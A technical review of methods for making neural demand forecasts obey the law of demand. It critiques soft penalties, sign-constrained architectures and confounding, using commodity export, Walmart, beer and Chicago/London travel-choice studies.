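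Ma and colleagues chose the weight by population-based training. They train many copies of the network with different settings and rank them by their loss on validation data. They then replace the worse half with slightly altered copies of the best, multiplying the penalty weight by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. If the validation loss measures forecasting error, this procedure has the same weakness as choosing the weight on the shop's held-out weeks, and it will tend to keep copies with a weaker penalty. Ten multiplications by 0.8 would cut the weight to about a tenth of its starting value. Ma and colleagues do not report the final weights.

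### Slopes between the training points

The penalty applies only to the slopes at the training months. A flexible network can satisfy it there and break the law everywhere else. For the shop without the season, consider the curve

q = 3p − 8 sin(π(p − 20)/5).

It gives 60 sales at a price of 20 and 90 at a price of 30, so it matches the records exactly. Its slope at both prices is about −2, which is the true effect, so the penalty is zero. But between the two prices the curve dips to 58, climbs to 92 and falls to 90. A shopkeeper who used it would still expect 30 extra sales from raising the price from 20 to 30.

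Training is unlikely to produce exactly this wave, and real records contain many more prices. But each recorded price comes with one combination of exchange rates, inventories and so on, and the penalty applies to the slope at that price only under that combination. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, point out that every training method for unconstrained networks has this limitation. They consider such methods unsuitable where regulators require the constraint, as in credit scoring.

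The penalty can bring only a small improvement at points where it was not applied. *MonoM* (2025) tested networks that estimate how many records a database query will match, a number that should never fall when the query becomes broader. It applied the penalty to one set of queries during training and evaluated the networks on another, where the share of satisfied constraints rose from 0.904 to 0.921.

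Developers can check more points. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) draws 1,024 random points from the whole input range at each training step, then raises the penalty weight until the network passes a mathematical verification. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proves for a similar set-up that the penalised solution approaches the fully constrained one as the weights tend to infinity, a limit that no training run reaches.

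Polo-Molina and colleagues instead certify a network after training, using an upper bound on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope is −2 at some price and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of price, it stays negative within 4 units of that price. If such neighbourhoods cover the whole input range, the law holds throughout. On the wavy curve the slope can change by about 3.2 per unit, so the method certifies only prices within 0.64 units of each recorded price, and most of the gap between 20 and 30 remains unproven. Ma and colleagues did neither kind of check.

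### Six months of forecasts

Ma and colleagues trained on data from December 2014 to June 2024 (115 months) and tested on July to December 2024. They compared PREIG with two statistical models (ARIMA and GARCH), a simple feed-forward network, a basic recurrent network and a plain GRU. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical error size in the units of each series, for the main comparisons.

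| Commodity | ARIMA | Basic recurrent network | GRU | PREIG | PREIG against GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 300.20 | 197.37 | 143.82 | 154.55 | 7% higher |
| Coal | 3.34 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 8% lower |
| Crude oil | 774.86 | 164.82 | 89.53 | 104.94 | 17% higher |
| Iron ore | 8336.04 | 922.49 | 627.95 | 685.23 | 9% higher |

PREIG beat all the older methods, often by a wide margin. But the plain GRU beat them too, and it had a lower error than PREIG on three of the four commodities. So most of the improvement over the older methods seems to come from the type of network, and the law does not consistently improve accuracy.

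The monthly coal forecasts listed by Ma and colleagues imply an RMSE of about 0.51 million tons for the GRU and 0.46 for PREIG, roughly twice the figures in the table. Even on coal, PREIG's lead comes from one month, December, when the GRU missed by 0.91 million tons and PREIG by 0.32. Over the other five months the GRU was more accurate. Coal exports rose a little every month from July to December. From August onwards, a forecast that repeated the previous month's exports would have had an RMSE of 0.39, against 0.50 for PREIG and 0.55 for the GRU, assuming that the previous month's figure was available in time.

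The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty either. PREIG also smooths its inputs by fitting polynomials to them, and uses the population-based tuning described above followed by two further optimisation methods. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the plain GRU had the same smoothing and tuning. If it did not, PREIG did worse on three commodities despite these extra steps, and the penalty may have reduced accuracy by more than the table shows. The extra steps themselves might also have made PREIG less accurate.

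Ma and colleagues aimed for more than accuracy, arguing that the penalty also keeps forecasts consistent with economic theory and makes them easier to interpret. But they report no slopes for either PREIG or the GRU, so readers cannot tell how often either network broke the law of demand. The GRU's slopes might already have been negative in every month, which would have left the penalty little to correct.

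In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) counted violations in ordinary networks trained on four standard data sets, with the best settings chosen for each. For each example, they used a solver to search for a second input that differed in only one feature and received a prediction in the wrong order. One network predicted the fuel economy of cars, which should fall as weight, engine size or horsepower rises. The solver found a violation for up to 50 per cent of that network's examples, and the highest figure across all the data sets was 98 per cent. A stress test like the one for the shop would have given a rougher count for the commodities.

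The test period was also calm, with coal exports changing by only about 6 per cent between July and December 2024, so the test was closer to out-of-sample than out-of-distribution. Energy prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, but those years were in the training period. A study that stopped training in 2020 could have tested whether the penalty helps in a price shock. Researchers studying travel choices in Chicago and London have run a test closer to this, on costlier trips.

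### Exports depend on sellers too

The law of demand describes how much buyers would take at each price, but PREIG forecasts monthly export volume, which depends on sellers as well. Exports also exclude what the producing country uses itself, so a higher world price can draw coal away from domestic users and raise exports.

Economists met this problem more than a century ago. In 1914 Henry Moore published an upward-sloping curve for pig iron, which he called a new type of demand curve. Philip Wright, whose later book introduced instrumental variables, reviewed Moore's work in 1915 and suggested that the curve might really describe supply. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) reproduces his warning: if ironmakers quadrupled their output in the belief that prices would rise in proportion, Moore "would not stand high as a prophet". *Who Invented Instrumental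 Variable Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) calls the review, which few people noticed at the time, the first known account in English of the identification problem in an empirical setting.

Working (1927), in the influential paper *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, argued that a line fitted to market prices and volumes may not have the same slope as the true demand curve. Each month has a demand curve, which shows what buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve, which shows what sellers would offer. Market records contain only the point where the two cross. If steel mills order more iron ore, the demand curve shifts and the crossing point moves up along the supply curve, so price and volume rise together. If a storm closes a port, the supply curve shifts and the crossing point moves along the demand curve, so the price rises while volume falls. When both curves move,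 the recorded points trace neither. Working argued that the fitted line is closer to the demand curve when supply varies more, and closer to the supply curve when demand varies more.

A simple model makes this exact. Let the quantity demanded be αp + u and the quantity supplied be βp + v, with everything in logarithms, so that α and β are the elasticities of demand and supply. The shifts u and v come from outside and are unrelated to each other. Setting the two quantities equal gives a price of (u − v)/(β − α), and a straight line fitted to many months of prices and quantities then has the slope

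(β · Var(u) + α · Var(v)) / (Var(u) + Var(v)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. The slope is an average of the supply and demand elasticities, weighted by how much each curve moves. Wright's own estimates for flaxseed, which Angrist and Krueger (2001), in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, report, were −0.8 for demand and 2.4 for supply. If the two curves fluctuate equally, the fitted slope is +0.8, the right size with the wrong sign. Supply shifts need three times the variance of demand shifts just to bring the slope down to zero. At nine times the variance it is −0.48, a little over half the true demand elasticity.

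A positive slope in commodity records can therefore correctly describe how exports and prices move together. The law of demand still holds in such a market, but it describes the demand curve, while the network forecasts the point where supply and demand cross. Forcing the slope to be negative applies the law to the wrong quantity, which can raise the forecasting error without improving the estimate of how buyers respond. This might explain PREIG's higher errors on three commodities, though six test months are too few to rule out chance.

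The correct sign of the slope depends on the other inputs. If they captured everything that shifts demand, the remaining price movements would come from supply, so the slope should be negative, like the demand curve's, and the penalty would be right. If they captured everything that shifts supply, the slope should be positive. PREIG includes some inputs of each kind, such as industrial production for demand and shipping rates for supply, so economic theory does not determine the sign. Spot and futures prices also usually move together, but the penalty depends only on the slope for the spot price with all other inputs held fixed. If the slope is −1 for the spot price and +2 for the futures price, a one-unit rise in both raises the forecast by 1 and incurs no penalty.

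Using earlier prices does not remove the problem. Ma and colleagues shifted each input by whatever delay gave the highest correlation with demand, so the network may rely on the price from some months before. This month's orders cannot affect an earlier price, but a steel boom can last many months and raise both the earlier price and this month's exports. Angrist and Krueger make the same objection to using past values as instruments when the hidden influences persist.

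The law of demand is not the cause of these difficulties. Even its best-known supposed exception proved consistent with it on reanalysis. The Victorian statistician Robert Giffen reported that English wheat consumption rose when the price of wheat rose. In *Giffen's Good*, Brunt reanalysed Giffen's data and found a significantly negative price elasticity once he had identified the demand curve correctly.

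To estimate the demand for flaxseed, Wright used yield per acre as an instrument, since it depends mostly on the weather. A commodity forecaster could look for similar supply shocks before imposing a sign. The law of demand is easier to apply in a shop, because the seller posts a price and customers then decide how much to buy. If the shop does not run out of stock, its sales records show how much customers demanded at that price.

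## Supermarket shelves: a network that cannot predict more sales at a higher price

Supermarket sales records reflect demand more directly than export volumes do, but estimates based on them can still have the wrong sign. In *Neural Network Approach to Demand Estimation and Dynamic Pricing in Retail*, Safonov (2024) tested a conventional econometric method on retail data. The method failed to give a negative price effect in 20 per cent of cases.

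Confounding causes some of these errors, but noise can cause them too. In *A Quasi-Bayes Approach to Nonparametric Demand Estimation with Economic Constraints*, Brand and Smith (2025) fitted very flexible demand curves to 12 grocery categories from an American supermarket chain, using instruments to deal with confounding. In the largest categories, at least one product still had a positive own-price effect in nearly 75 per cent of markets (a market is one area in one week). Brand and Smith explain that such flexible curves produce noisy estimates.

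PREIG's penalty discourages wrong signs only at the training months. A developer can instead choose an architecture that rules them out at every price.

### Signs on the weights

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output never falls as the sum rises. If the weight on the price is negative or zero, raising the price cannot raise the neuron's output. If this is true of every neuron that receives the price, and all later layers use only positive or zero weights, raising the price cannot raise the forecast either.

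Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace this technique back to 1993. In their version, each connection has an ordinary weight w, but the first layer uses −|w| for a price, |w| for an input that should raise sales, and w itself for an input such as the season, whose effect could go either way. Later layers use |w| for every connection. Gradient descent can then change w freely without making the network predict more sales at a higher price.

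The guarantee covers every price and every combination of the other inputs, including those that never occurred in the data, so the network cannot produce a wavy curve like the one that satisfied PREIG's penalty at two prices. But the architecture does not remove confounding. If the season is not an input, the network still gives the flat line for the two-season shop.

### Curves that bend both ways

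With ReLU alone, this construction can produce only convex functions, so the response to a price can only weaken as the price rises. A ReLU neuron that computes max(0, 30 − p) falls until the price reaches 30 and then stays at zero. A sum of many such neurons with positive weights is steepest at low prices and then flattens out. Such a curve cannot describe shoppers who tolerate a price up to some limit and then leave.

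Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate the problem with the function x³ between −1 and 1, which bends one way below zero and the other way above it. Increasing the number of neurons from 2 to 32 brought no significant improvement. Their solution is to derive two more activation functions from the original and use each of the three on some of the neurons in a layer. Starting from ReLU, they are:

- convex: max(0, x), which is ReLU itself
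- concave: min(0, x), which is negative below zero and flat above it
- bounded: x itself between −1 and 1, and constant outside that range.

None of these ever falls as x rises, so the rule about signs still works. Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let the convex neuron compute A = max(0, 20 − p) and the concave neuron compute B = min(0, 30 − p), and let predicted sales be

q = 40 + 2A + 2B.

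| Price | Convex neuron A | Concave neuron B | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 35 | 0 | −5 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

Prices below 20 attract extra buyers, sales do not change between 20 and 30, and buyers leave once the price passes 30. If B used ReLU as well, predicted sales would be 80 at a price of 15, 60 at 20 and 40 at any price from 30 upwards, so they would no longer fall at high prices. Later weights must not be negative, because with a weight of −2 on B, predicted sales would rise from 40 to 50 as the price went from 30 to 35.

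A single layer of convex and concave neurons still cannot produce a sales curve that is flat at both ends and drops in the middle, which is the shape to expect when most shoppers have the same price limit in mind. Adding a bounded neuron makes this possible. If C is that neuron's output for the input 25 − p, then 40 + 10C is 50 at any price up to 24 and 30 at any price from 26. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that networks with bounded neurons can approximate any continuous monotone function over a limited range of inputs, using at most as many layers as there are inputs. In their experiments, though, networks with mostly unbounded neurons were easier to train.

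*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ReLU alone is enough if the network has at least four layers and all its weights are negative or zero. A negative weight flips a ReLU neuron's output upside down, turning a convex curve into a concave one, and a second negative weight restores the original direction.

A developer can also build the demand curve directly. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando did this because confounding had produced counter-intuitive demand curves. One small network estimates demand at full price, and another helps set how steeply demand rises within each of several equal discount ranges. Suppose demand is 100 units at full price and rises by 0.5 units per percentage point over the first ten points of discount, 2 over the next ten and 1 over the ten after that. A 25 per cent discount then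 gives 100 + 5 + 20 + 5 = 130 units. Since the increases cannot be negative, a larger discount never lowers the forecast.

### Walmart's Monodense model

*Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues, 2026) uses Runje and Shankaranarayana's layer to estimate price elasticities at Walmart. Garg and colleagues consider price experiments impractical there because the company sells millions of items in thousands of stores and does not charge two prices for the same item in the same store at the same time. The model therefore learns only from past sales.

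Each row of the data pairs two months, up to 12 months apart, for a single item. The network estimates the item's sales in the later month from three groups of inputs: the price in that month (P), the percentage change in price since the earlier month (S), and everything else (X), such as stock levels, competitors' prices, holidays and the item's brand and category. The data contain more than a billion rows, but pairing months creates many rows from few sales figures. An item on sale in all 24 months of the training period produces 210 rows from 24 monthly totals.

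When Garg and colleagues fed the price into the network at the start, along with the other inputs, the forecasts lost their sensitivity to it, so they introduced it near the end, through the constrained layer. To estimate price elasticity, they ran the trained network at two prices and compared the predicted sales.

They trained on two years of data and tested on the following three months. They compared their network with boosted trees and with double machine learning, which removes the variation in sales and price that other variables explain, then relates what is left of one to what is left of the other.

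| Model | Sign constraint on price | Weighted error of sales forecasts | Average error of elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodense network | Yes | 30.9% | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees | Yes | 35.9% | 0.42 |
| Double machine learning | No | 36.1% | 0.43 |

The network's advantage cannot be attributed to the constraint, because the boosted trees were constrained too. Garg and colleagues did not test the same network with an ordinary layer in place of the constrained one, which would have isolated the constraint's effect. The constrained trees were barely better than double machine learning, which had no constraint and gave some items positive elasticities. The sales error for double machine learning also comes only from its outcome model, which normally forecasts sales without using the price, so that error is weak evidence of how well the method estimates price effects.

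Better sales forecasts do not necessarily lead to more reliable elasticities, although Garg and colleagues argue that they do. In the two-season shop, the line with the wrong sign forecast sales perfectly. The elasticity errors are therefore the more important result, and they depend on the "ground truth" elasticities used to measure them. Garg and colleagues call these "known" in one place and "actual observed elasticities" in another, but do not explain how they obtained them or for how many items.

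The comparison would be good evidence if the figures came from price experiments. Figures from past sales and prices could contain the same confounding as the training data, and a model could score well by reproducing it. The size of the errors is also hard to judge, because Garg and colleagues report neither typical elasticities nor margins of error. An average error of 0.36 is small if most elasticities are around −3 but large if they are around −0.5.

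### A second route for the price

The Monodense network's guarantee has a gap. Price enters the network twice, as P and as part of S, but Garg and colleagues describe a constraint only on P. That constraint alone does not control the full response to price, because price also enters through S.

If the earlier price was P₀, then S = 100(P − P₀)/P₀. Raising P by one unit also raises S by 100/P₀, so the full effect on predicted sales is

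∂f/∂P + (100/P₀) · ∂f/∂S.

The first term can't be positive, but the second can, and if it is large enough the network predicts more sales at a higher price.

Confounding makes this likely. Suppose the two-season shop's records omit the season and each row pairs an earlier week with a later one, with all four combinations of seasons equally common. An analyst fits q = a + bP + cS and requires that b not be positive. The best fit has b = 0 and c ≈ 0.35, because a price increase since the earlier week often means that high season has started. If the shop charged 20 in the earlier week and now charges 30, S rises from 0 to 50 and predicted sales go up by about 18 units. Sales would actually fall by 20, so the predicted response to price has the wrong sign even though b satisfies the constraint.

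Garg and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated S when they changed P to estimate elasticities. If they held S fixed, no elasticity could be positive, but the estimates would omit part of the response. If they recalculated S, the architecture does not guarantee their claim that the elasticities are always negative. The boosted trees used the same data, so constraining only P would leave them with the same problem.

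One remedy is to constrain S as well. Another is to replace S with the earlier price P₀. The network can compute the percentage change from P and P₀, so it loses no information, and P₀ needs no constraint because changing today's price does not affect it.

Promotion markers can provide a similar way around a price constraint. Burda and Campbell (2025), in *Constrained Bayesian Neural Network Utility in the Design of Price Promotions*, modelled the coffee purchases of 1,413 American households. In their network, a product's appeal to a shopper cannot rise with its own price, but the constraint does not cover a separate input that marks products on sale. When they simulated a 15 per cent price cut on a large can of Folgers coffee, they also switched this marker on. The network predicted an extra $88 of coffee revenue in one month across two shops, against about $4 from a simpler model with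 a linear formula. Some of the predicted gain may come from the sale marker rather than the lower price. The comparison also doesn't isolate the constraint's effect, because Burda and Campbell did not test an unconstrained network.

### Beer prices with room for exceptions

Heredia and Roncel (2026), who work at the Barcelona brewer Damm, take a softer approach in *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials*. They used weekly beer sales from Dominick's, an American supermarket chain. Current prices enter their model, ICDN, only through a separate set of price terms. The rest of the network sets the strength of those terms based on the shop, the season, promotions and past sales.

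The model predicts the logarithm of sales, so its slope with respect to the logarithm of price is the elasticity. The main own-price term always has a negative coefficient. Heredia and Roncel add smooth curves and interactions with other products' prices, which can outweigh the main term and make the elasticity positive in places. They therefore penalize any own-price elasticity above 0 or below −5, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance outside that range. It works on the same principle as PREIG's penalty but also limits the size of the effect. They deliberately allow exceptions where the data support them strongly enough.

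Of 27,390 combinations of shop and product, 14 per cent never changed price. The researchers kept 2,656 with at least a year of sales and several price changes, and excluded those whose price changes coincided too closely with promotions. These filters improve the chance of measuring a price effect before any constraint applies.

The baseline for ICDN was a log-log regression, the standard simple model in retail, which gives each product a constant elasticity. The test used five products and five successive periods, with training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones.

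| Measure | ICDN | Log-log regression |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with the higher R² (share of variation explained) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Matched comparisons with the smaller average error | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Negative own-price elasticities | 100% | 99.1% |
| Typical width of the 95% interval for own-price elasticity | 1.02 | 2.68 |

ICDN forecast modestly better than the regression out of sample. In the typical matched comparison, its average error was lower by about 0.03 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 3 per cent of sales. Across the five periods, the differences in average error were not statistically significant, although the difference in R² was. The improvement could come from ICDN's richer inputs or from its flexible curves, because the regression used fewer inputs and Heredia and Roncel leave comparisons with other neural networks to future work.

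After the filtering, even the regression, which had no constraint, gave negative elasticities in 99.1 per cent of cases. That left the constraint almost nothing to correct, so the signs are little evidence that it helped. In Monodense's training data, by contrast, sales and prices often moved together.

ICDN's elasticities varied much less when Heredia and Roncel retrained it on resampled data. Stable estimates can still be wrong, and part of this stability comes from assumptions. Heredia and Roncel began training with an own-price elasticity of about −2, which matched a simple regression on the filtered data, and when choosing the model's settings they also favoured versions whose median elasticity was within 0.3 of −2. A second regression, which compared each product only with itself in the same shop and adjusted for each week, gave −2.97. Under their scoring formula, a model with a median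 of −2.97 would have lost about a third of its own-price score.

The right elasticity also depends on how broadly the product is defined. Heredia and Roncel cite earlier research on Dominick's that found elasticities between −0.13 and −0.22 for broad types of beer. Shoppers can switch brands, so sales of a single product should respond to price much more strongly than sales of beer as a whole.

Heredia and Roncel describe their elasticities as slopes of a demand curve fitted under the shops' existing pricing, and do not claim that they are causal effects. They suggest combining the method with random price experiments in future.

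### Beer, cake mix and frosting

A shop also needs to know how one product's price affects sales of another. This is the cross-price effect, and the law of demand does not determine its sign. If two beers are substitutes, a higher price for one sends buyers to the other, so the effect is positive. If two products are complements, which people buy together, a higher price for one reduces sales of both, so the effect is negative. In Brand and Smith's example of a supermarket's baking shelf, two brands of cake mix are substitutes, while cake mix and frosting are complements.

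For this reason, ICDN's penalty does not favour either sign for cross-price elasticities and only discourages values outside the range from −1 to 1. ICDN's estimates were positive in 91 per cent of 544 matched comparisons, as one would expect for competing beers, while the log-log regression's were positive in only 34 per cent. The two models agreed on the sign 40 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for own-price effects. Heredia and Roncel consider ICDN's pattern more plausible but warn against reading it as causal evidence of substitution.

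Confounding can easily reverse the sign of a cross-price effect. Suppose a shop discounts two competing beers before a holiday, when people buy more beer anyway. Sales of the first beer are high in the weeks when the second is cheap. A model with no holiday variable may attribute some of those sales to the second beer's low price and treat the two as complements. An analyst is less likely to spot this error than a positive own-price effect, because many pairs of products really do have a negative cross-price effect.

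Some cross-price signs are known well enough to impose. Brand and Smith tested this on simulated markets with four products, where they knew the true elasticities and had valid instruments. In a market of substitutes, the mean squared error in the cross-price elasticities was 0.025 when they required only that each product's sales fall as its own price rises. The error fell to 0.001 when they also required that all the products be substitutes and that each product's own price matter more than all the others combined. In a market with two groups of complementary products, adding the correct signs within and between the groups cut the error from 0.026 to 0.013.

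These gains depend on choosing the right signs, and in the simulations Brand and Smith imposed only constraints they knew to be true. For the real supermarket data, they had to choose the signs from their knowledge of the products. They treated all products as substitutes in ten categories and allowed for complements in the other two. An analyst who required cake mix and frosting to be substitutes would build in an error that more sales data could not correct.

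## Travel choices in Chicago and London: testing the law of demand on costlier trips

In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) used two travel surveys to train networks to predict how people travel, with and without a penalty for breaking the law of demand. They tested both versions on ordinary trips and on trips that cost more than any in the training data. The researchers who built the Walmart, coffee and beer models did not train unconstrained versions of their networks for comparison.

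The surveys cover 26,099 trips in Chicago and 81,086 in London. Feng and colleagues grouped travel into three modes: driving, public transport, and active travel (walking or cycling). For each trip, the network receives the travel time by each mode, the cost of driving and of public transport, and details of the traveller, such as the number of cars in the household.

Trip length is a confounder in these data, much as the season was in the shop. Longer trips usually cost more and are harder to make on foot, so fares and the share of people taking the train can rise together. Travel times capture much of the difference in trip length. But time and cost tend to rise together, so a network may still attribute part of the effect of a long trip to its cost.

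### Turning utilities into probabilities

A shop's model predicts a quantity, but each traveller picks one mode. Choice models therefore give every mode a utility, a number that stands for how attractive it is to that traveller, and convert the utilities V into probabilities P:

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

Suppose the utilities are 1 for driving, 0 for the train and −1 for active travel. The probabilities of choosing them are then 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If a higher toll lowers the utility of driving to 0.5, the probabilities become 55, 33 and 12 per cent.

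The standard model, the multinomial logit, calculates the utility of each travel option with a linear formula. The utility of driving, for example, includes one coefficient times the driving time and another times the driving cost. If the cost coefficient is negative, a higher cost lowers the probability of driving for every traveller, so an analyst can check this effect by looking at the sign of that coefficient.

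Feng and colleagues replaced the formulas with a network of four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Every input can then affect every utility, which creates another way to violate the law of demand. Suppose the toll lowers the utility of driving to 0.5, but the network also lowers the other two utilities by 1 each. The probability of driving rises from 67 to 77 per cent, although its utility fell. Salvadé and Hillel (2024), in *RUMBoost*, prevented this in a decision-tree model of the London survey by letting each mode's utility depend only on that mode's own attributes and on the traveller.

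### Scoring obedience and fit

To measure how often a network obeys the law, Feng and colleagues raise a mode's cost slightly for each traveller, hold the other inputs fixed, and check whether the predicted probability of that mode falls. The regularity score is the share of travellers for whom it does:

B = (1/N) Σ 1{ΔPₙ/Δxₙ < ε}

Here N is the number of travellers, ΔPₙ/Δxₙ is the change in probability per unit of cost for traveller n, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold ε is a small negative number in the strong version of the score and a small positive number in the weak version, where travellers who do not respond to cost also count as obeying the law. If four travellers have slopes of −0.03, −0.01, 0 and +0.02, the strong score is 0.5 and the weak score is 0.75. Scores below are strong unless noted.

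Even a logit with a negative cost coefficient can score slightly below 1, because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly changes with cost. The score also ignores the size of the response, so a network whose predictions respond a tenth as much as real travellers do can still score 1.

The main measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the modes people chose. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. A log-likelihood of −1,356 over 2,000 trips corresponds to a typical probability of 51 per cent for the chosen mode.

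### Penalising the sign of a slope or its size

Feng and colleagues' main penalty works much like PREIG's, adding up only the slopes with the wrong sign. It covers only a mode's response to its own attributes, such as the effect of driving costs on driving. They tried applying it separately to the slopes of the probabilities, the utilities and the log-likelihood.

They compared the sign penalty with a penalty on the size of the slopes, which computer scientists commonly use to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The size penalty adds up the squares of all the slopes, whatever their sign. With slopes of −4, −1 and +2, the sign penalty is 2. The size penalty is 16 + 1 + 4 = 21, of which 17 comes from the two slopes with the correct sign. Training with the size penalty therefore shrinks the correct slopes as well as the wrong one.

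The size penalty failed. On Chicago trips chosen at random, the plain network had a regularity of 0.888. The three forms of the size penalty lowered this to 0.857, 0.815 and 0.706, and made the fit slightly worse. As the weight on the penalty increased, the predicted demand curves became almost flat. The weak score then approached 1 while the strong score approached 0, because hardly any traveller in the model responded to cost. Feng and colleagues did not report this penalty in their other tests.

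### Results on ordinary and costly trips

Each city had three data sets. The large one had 10,000 random trips, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The small one had 1,000 random trips for training and validation, plus 500 for testing. The sorted one had 10,000 trips ranked by cost, with the most expensive fifth held out for testing. Feng and colleagues trained every network ten times and averaged the scores. They used the validation trips to choose the penalty weight, aiming to balance fit and regularity.

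The table compares the plain network with the same network trained with the sign penalty. Each range runs from the worst to the best result among the penalty's three forms.

| Test trips | Regularity, plain | Regularity, penalised | Log-likelihood, plain | Log-likelihood, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sample, Chicago | 0.888 | 0.982 to 0.991 | −1351.9 | −1350.2 to −1344.3 |
| Large sample, London | 0.950 | 0.994 to 0.997 | −1292.0 | −1305.0 to −1288.6 |
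| Small sample, Chicago | 0.664 | 0.985 | −375.1 | −374.2 to −367.9 |
| Small sample, London | 0.904 | 0.992 to 0.999 | −322.6 | −335.2 to −317.8 |
| Costliest fifth, Chicago | 0.317 | 0.857 to 0.923 | −1356.1 | −1243.5 to −1167.9 |
| Costliest fifth, London | 0.185 | 0.907 to 0.979 | −1137.9 | −1112.1 to −1108.4 |

With 10,000 randomly sampled trips, the plain network's predictions already followed the law of demand for about nine travellers in ten, and the penalty corrected most of the rest without much effect on fit. In Chicago, the penalty raised the typical probability of the chosen mode from 50.9 to at most 51.1 per cent. Increasing the penalty's weight eventually reduced the fit. A developer with plenty of data can therefore use the penalty to make a network follow the law more consistently with little loss of fit, but should not expect better predictions.

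With 1,000 trips, the plain Chicago network violated the law of demand for a third of travellers. The penalty on probability slopes raised regularity to 0.985 and improved the log-likelihood by about 2 per cent. The share of trips for which the network ranked the chosen mode first barely changed (0.705 without the penalty and 0.703 with it). In London, the penalty on utility slopes improved the fit, but the other two forms of penalty made it worse.

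The largest gains came on the costliest trips. The penalty on utility slopes did best in both cities, raising regularity from 0.317 to 0.923 in Chicago and from 0.185 to 0.979 in London. In Chicago the log-likelihood improved from −1356.1 to −1167.9, and the typical probability of the chosen mode rose from 51 to 56 per cent. In London that probability rose much less, from 56.6 to 57.5 per cent. The penalty also made training more reliable, reducing the standard deviation of the Chicago log-likelihood across the ten runs from 134 for the plain network to 28.

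Checking the plain networks only on trips in the same cost range as their training trips would have given a developer little warning that their regularity would drop on costlier trips. The Chicago network scored 0.883 for regularity on validation trips in that range and 0.317 on the costlier trips. In London, the score fell from 0.724 to 0.185.

A developer who judged the penalties by their fit on familiar trips could have rejected the best one. In London, the penalty on utility slopes lowered the log-likelihood from −4554.5 to −4806.0 on the training trips and from −698.5 to −713.6 on the validation trips, yet it improved the fit on the costlier trips. The same thing happened, more severely, on the shop's held-out weeks. Choosing the penalty's weight by validation error alone, which may have been the method used for PREIG, would have favoured a weaker penalty here.

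### What sorting by cost tests

The rise in regularity is close to guaranteed, because the penalty pushes the network towards exactly what the score measures. The rise is a little more informative on the costliest trips, because Feng and colleagues applied the penalty only at the training trips and the better behaviour carried over to higher costs. The log-likelihood is a more independent test, because the penalty does not directly favour a higher value, and an assumption that did not fit these travellers could have lowered it.

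A better log-likelihood still does not show that the network responds correctly to a price change. Nobody in either survey faced an experimental change in fares or tolls. According to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), checking whether a model has recovered people's preferences requires interventions or data with known underlying parameters.

The most expensive trips also differ from the others in more than cost. In Chicago, Feng and colleagues sorted trips by the cost of driving, which averaged $6.98 in the training trips and $15.95 in the test trips. The average driving time rose from about 10 minutes to 28, and the average time by active travel from 36 minutes to more than three hours. In London, where they sorted trips by the cost of public transport, the average cost rose from £0.98 to £3.97, and the average number of transfers from 0.16 to 1.2. A fare rise makes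 the same trips more expensive, whereas this test replaces short, cheap trips with long, expensive ones. Better results on this test could therefore reflect better predictions for long trips as much as for price rises.

Feng and colleagues say that sorting the data imitates applying one city's travel patterns to another, as planners do when they cite ridership elsewhere to support a new subway. But the imitation is limited, because both groups of trips come from the same survey. Another city would have different streets, wages, parking rules and habits, many of which are missing from the inputs. Training on Chicago and testing on London would have been a harder test, though the two surveys record somewhat different details about travellers.

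A model can obey the law of demand and still predict poorly in new conditions. On the costliest Chicago trips, the logit's regularity was 0.984, but its log-likelihood was −2025.7, far worse than even the plain network's. Giving each of the three modes a probability of one third would have scored about −2197. The logit still ranked the chosen mode first on 72 per cent of these trips, so it must have given very low probabilities to the chosen modes on many of the others. The cause is probably its linear formula. If each extra hour of walking lowers utility by a fixed amount, three-hour walks produce much larger gaps between the utilities than half-hour walks do, and the model becomes far too confident.

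### Hard constraints on a simpler model

Feng and colleagues ran the same tests on TasteNet, a hybrid of a logit model and a neural network. A small network computes each traveller's time and cost coefficients from personal details, and a linear formula uses them to calculate the utilities. Because each utility is linear in cost, a developer can impose the law of demand as a hard constraint on the cost coefficient. If the network's output is b, the coefficient can be −exp(−b), which is always negative, or −max(0, −b), which is negative or zero.

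The version that allows zero has the same weakness as the shop example, where the sign constraint produced a flat line. On the large random sample from Chicago, its weak regularity was 1.000 and its strong regularity was 0.426. This means it never broke the law of demand, but for most travellers its predictions did not respond clearly to cost.

The exponential version avoided this, and its results on the costliest trips depended on the city. In London, the constraint raised the hybrid's regularity from 0.313 to 0.982 and improved its log-likelihood from −1221.1 to −1150.1, a larger gain than any soft penalty gave the same model. In Chicago, the constraint worsened the log-likelihood from −1485.9 to −1995.0, close to the logit's score.

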